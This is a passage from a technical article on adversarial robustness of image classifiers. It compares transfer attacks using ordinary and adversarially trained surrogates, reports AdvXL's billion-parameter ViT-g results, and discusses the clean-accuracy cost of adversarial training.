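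One defended model, which combines a robust Swin-L with an ordinary ConvNeXt V2, ranked second of the nine models under AutoAttack, but several transfer attacks fooled it more often than they fooled models with plain adversarial training. The team suspects the ConvNeXt V2 is responsible because it resembles the surrogates. Although white-box robustness was otherwise a fairly good guide to transfer resistance, this exception is a reason to test both.

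### Matching the surrogate to the target

An attacker can also download defended models. Djilani and colleagues repeated their attacks using an adversarially trained WideResNet-101-2 as the surrogate instead of an ordinary one. Success rates against defended targets rose by about 6 percentage points on average. The success rate of GHOST, which randomly varies the surrogate's internal connections to imitate an ensemble, rose from 0.53% to 8.16% on Swin-L. That of BASES, which uses several surrogates and adjusts their weights after querying the target, rose from 1.26% to 12.55%.

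Against an ordinary ResNet-50, attacks using an adversarially trained surrogate had success rates 35 points lower on average than those using ordinary surrogates. GHOST's success rate fell from 49.4% to 18.0%.

The team also measured the cosine between surrogate and target gradients on 1,000 images. Gradients from defended targets aligned better with those from defended surrogates than with those from ordinary ones, even when target and surrogate differed a lot in architecture and size. This fits the idea that adversarial training removes much of what is peculiar to one network's gradient and leaves what defended networks share.

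AutoAttack fooled Swin-L on 26% of images at 4/255. If success grows roughly in proportion to the budget up to that point, GHOST's success rates of 0.53% and 8.16% match those of white-box attacks with about 2% and 31% of that budget. On the linear account, the alignment A therefore rises from about 0.02 to about 0.3.

Low alignment with ordinary surrogates accounts for only part of Swin-L's resistance. An ordinary ResNet-50 had an estimated alignment of 0.05 in the CLIP benchmark, two or three times Swin-L's. The difference in white-box robustness is larger. Half a grey level was enough to fool the ordinary ResNet-50 on the median image, while four grey levels fool Swin-L on only a quarter of images. Most of Swin-L's protection therefore seems to come from its margin and small gradient, which an attacker can't remove by changing surrogates.

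### Do defended models make better surrogates?

*Defense That Attacks*, by Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), seems at first to contradict the RobustBlack results. The team adversarially trained 36 architectures on ImageNet-1K and compared them with normally trained versions. The largest was a ViT-L with 304 million parameters. To save computation, they used "free" adversarial training, in which a single backward pass updates both the weights and the perturbation.

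The transfer test uses four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in both versions. The attack, MIG, combines momentum with gradients averaged over 20 copies of the image, ranging from almost black to its original brightness. The table gives mean target accuracy in percent on 2,000 images at 16/255.

| Surrogates | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
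|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9 | 48.1 |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6 | 13.2 |

Adversarially trained surrogates do better in both columns. The team calls this a security paradox because each developer who releases a defended model also gives attackers a better surrogate.

The 13.2% is far below the 86% in TA-Bench, but the two tests used very different perturbation budgets. Awad and colleagues trained their models at 2/255 and attacked them at 16/255. They also didn't preselect images, and their defended targets correctly label only about 65% of clean images.

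The paper's white-box results also allow an estimate of alignment. Averaged over the largest defended models in the target families, PGD leaves about 51% accuracy at 1/255, 36% at 2/255, 16% at 4/255 and 10% at 5/255. Transfer attacks leave 48.1% with ordinary surrogates and 13.2% with defended ones, equivalent to white-box attacks at about 1.2/255 and 4.5/255. Dividing these by 16/255 gives alignments of roughly 0.07 and 0.28. The second figure is close to the 0.3 for Swin-L, although the models, attack and budget were all different. So the defended targets failed mostly because their margins were too narrow for the budget, and probably not because they were unusually well aligned with the surrogates.

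Against ordinary targets, though, defended surrogates helped in one study and hurt in the other, probably in large part because the perturbation budgets differed. In TA-Bench, too, the defended ResNet-50 was the better surrogate for the combined attack only at 16/255. Awad and colleagues' maps of which pixels influence a prediction suggest a reason. For a picture of an ostrich, a defended DenseNet relied on the head, body and legs, while an ordinary one relied on feather texture and patches of background. Changing the apparent shape of a head probably takes a larger perturbation than disturbing a texture, but more networks depend on that shape. The strength of the surrogate's adversarial training may also matter, since Springer and colleagues had found that slightly robust surrogates transfer better than very robust ones.

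The paradox therefore holds at large budgets, but it is a weak argument against adversarial training, because attackers can still download someone else's defended model if a developer leaves their own undefended.

### AdvXL

The defended models above, apart from the Swin-ConvNeXt ensemble, have at most about 300 million parameters. Almost all of them were trained on ImageNet alone. Wang, Li and colleagues used a method called AdvXL to train a ViT-g with 1.01 billion parameters on DataComp-1B, a set of about 1.3 billion web images with captions. This ViT-g is the only adversarially trained classifier discussed here that counts as foundation-scale.

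AdvXL saves computation by splitting training into a long, cheap stage and a short, expensive one. For the ViT-g it worked like this:

1. Train on 5.12 billion samples shrunk to 84 pixels wide, with a two-step attack.
2. Train on 38.4 million samples at 224 pixels, with a three-step attack.
3. Finish with 6.4 million samples at 336 pixels.

Web images have captions instead of ImageNet labels, so the first-stage attack alters each image to push its embedding away from its caption's embedding. A frozen CLIP text encoder embeds the captions, and training updates only the image encoder.

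In a test with ViT-B on ImageNet-1K, the short second stage raised accuracy under attack from 39.3% to 52.5%. Training at full resolution throughout reached 54.5% but took about four times as much computation.

The ViT-g kept 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255 on the 5,000 ImageNet validation images that RobustBench uses. The previous best was 59.6%, from the ARES-Bench team's Swin-L. Part of that 11.4-point gain comes from higher clean accuracy (83.9% against 78.9%). Of the images each model labelled correctly before the attack, AutoAttack made the ViT-g misclassify about 15% and the Swin-L about 24%, so robustness also improved by a large margin.

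The 71.0% still appears to be the record. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 30 ImageNet models from RobustBench, the best of which, a modified Swin-L, reaches 62.1%. The newest of these models dates from 2024, so the leaderboard may be missing recent work as well as AdvXL. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) still uses AdvXL encoders as robust baselines.

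### Separating size from data in AdvXL

Wang, Li and colleagues also trained smaller models on smaller datasets. The next table gives accuracy in percent; the attack is 20-step white-box PGD at 4/255. "Share kept" is accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy. Sample counts cover only the low-compute training stage and include repeats.

| Model | Data added to ImageNet-1K | Samples | Clean | Under PGD | Share kept |
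|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | None | 256 million | 73.0 | 52.5 | 72 |
| ViT-L/16 | None | 256 million | 74.8 | 54.7 | 73 |
| ViT-H/14 | None | 256 million | 76.5 | 54.9 | 72 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 75.8 | 56.1 | 74 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 77.2 | 58.3 | 76 |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 79.0 | 60.5 | 77 |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 80.5 | 62.2 | 77 |
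| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 83.3 | 68.2 | 82 |

With ImageNet-1K alone, larger models gain very little. Accuracy under attack rises by 2.2 points from ViT-B to ViT-L and by 0.2 from ViT-L to ViT-H, and the share of accuracy kept under attack hardly changes. With ImageNet-21K, going from ViT-L to ViT-H adds 2.2 points. The team concludes that larger models need more data to benefit from their size, as the 2021 Google study found for unaltered photographs.

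The ViT-L with 256 million samples is the cleanest test of the effect of more data. Replacing ImageNet-1K with the roughly ten times larger ImageNet-21K, for the same length of training, added 1.4 points. Training about three times as long on the larger set added another 2.2. The much bigger gains from web-scale data also came with longer training, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the extra images.

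The one direct comparison of model size at the largest scale is between a ViT-H and a ViT-g trained on the same data with the same schedule. The ViT-H reached 69.8% accuracy under AutoAttack and the ViT-g reached 71.0%, a difference of 60 images out of 5,000. Their clean accuracy is identical. The paper lists the ViT-H at 304 million parameters, but that is the usual count for a ViT-L, and a ViT-H normally has about 632 million.

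Architecture mattered more than size in one comparison. On ImageNet-1K, a ConvNeXt-B beat a ViT-B by 1.7 points under PGD, but with LAION-400M, a ViT-L beat a ConvNeXt-L by 3.7 points.

The training objective has a much larger effect than any of these factors. Of the models trained without adversarial examples that Bhojanapalli and colleagues attacked with white-box PGD, the best kept 24.7% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 1/255, after pretraining on 14 million images. AdvXL's adversarially trained ViT-B, which has 86 million parameters and was trained only on ImageNet-1K, kept 52.5% at 4/255.

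Nobody appears to have published results for the ViT-g against adversarial images made on other models. On the linear account, its white-box accuracy is a lower limit, so it should classify at least about 71% of transferred images correctly at 4/255. If its alignment with a defended surrogate is also about 0.3, transferred images at 8/255 would reduce its accuracy no more than a white-box attack at 2.4/255, and the 71% limit would still hold. At 16/255 the equivalent white-box attack is 4.8/255, slightly above the 4/255 at which the AdvXL team tested the model.

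### Lower clean accuracy

Bunzel compared the 30 RobustBench ImageNet models with ordinary versions of the same architectures. On clean images, the defended models were 8.5 points less accurate on average, ranging from 20.5 points worse to 0.4 points better. Some of the ordinary baselines use older training recipes, so the true loss in accuracy may be somewhat larger.

Whether adversarial training is worth the lost accuracy depends on how often attacks happen. An ordinary Swin-B classifies 83.4% of clean images correctly, and the adversarially trained one 76.2%. Suppose a transfer attack leaves the ordinary model with half of its correct answers, as the combined attack from ResNet-152 did in TA-Bench, and the adversarially trained model with 95% of its own. The adversarially trained model then makes fewer mistakes overall only if attackers have altered at least about a fifth of the images.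 That share is implausible for a photo-sorting service. A content filter might still use the adversarially trained model, because a single successful attack could do much more harm than an ordinary mistake.

Adversarial training reduces clean accuracy less at larger scale. AdvXL's ViT-g is more accurate on clean images than the ordinarily trained Swin-B, though it is about seven points below 91.0%, the best ImageNet result Bunzel lists for an ordinarily trained model.

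### Attacks outside the training budget

Adversarial training gives no guarantee against perturbations beyond those used in training, and protection falls steadily as perturbations get larger. Awad and colleagues trained a ViT-L at 2/255 that labels 72.4% of clean images correctly. Under white-box PGD, its accuracy is 36.6% at 2/255, 12.6% at 4/255 and 6.7% at 5/255.

Changing the kind of limit can have a similar effect. AdvXL trained only against perturbations with a limit on the change to each pixel value. Under AutoAttack with a limit on Euclidean length instead, the ViT-g kept 70.4% accuracy, almost the same as before. When the limit applied to the sum of all the changes, its accuracy fell to 46.7%. This limit lets an attacker change a few dozen pixel values from black to full brightness and leave the rest alone, whereas the model had learned to withstand faint changes across the whole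 image. The ARES-Bench team's Swin-B fell further on the same test, from 56.2% to 23.9%.
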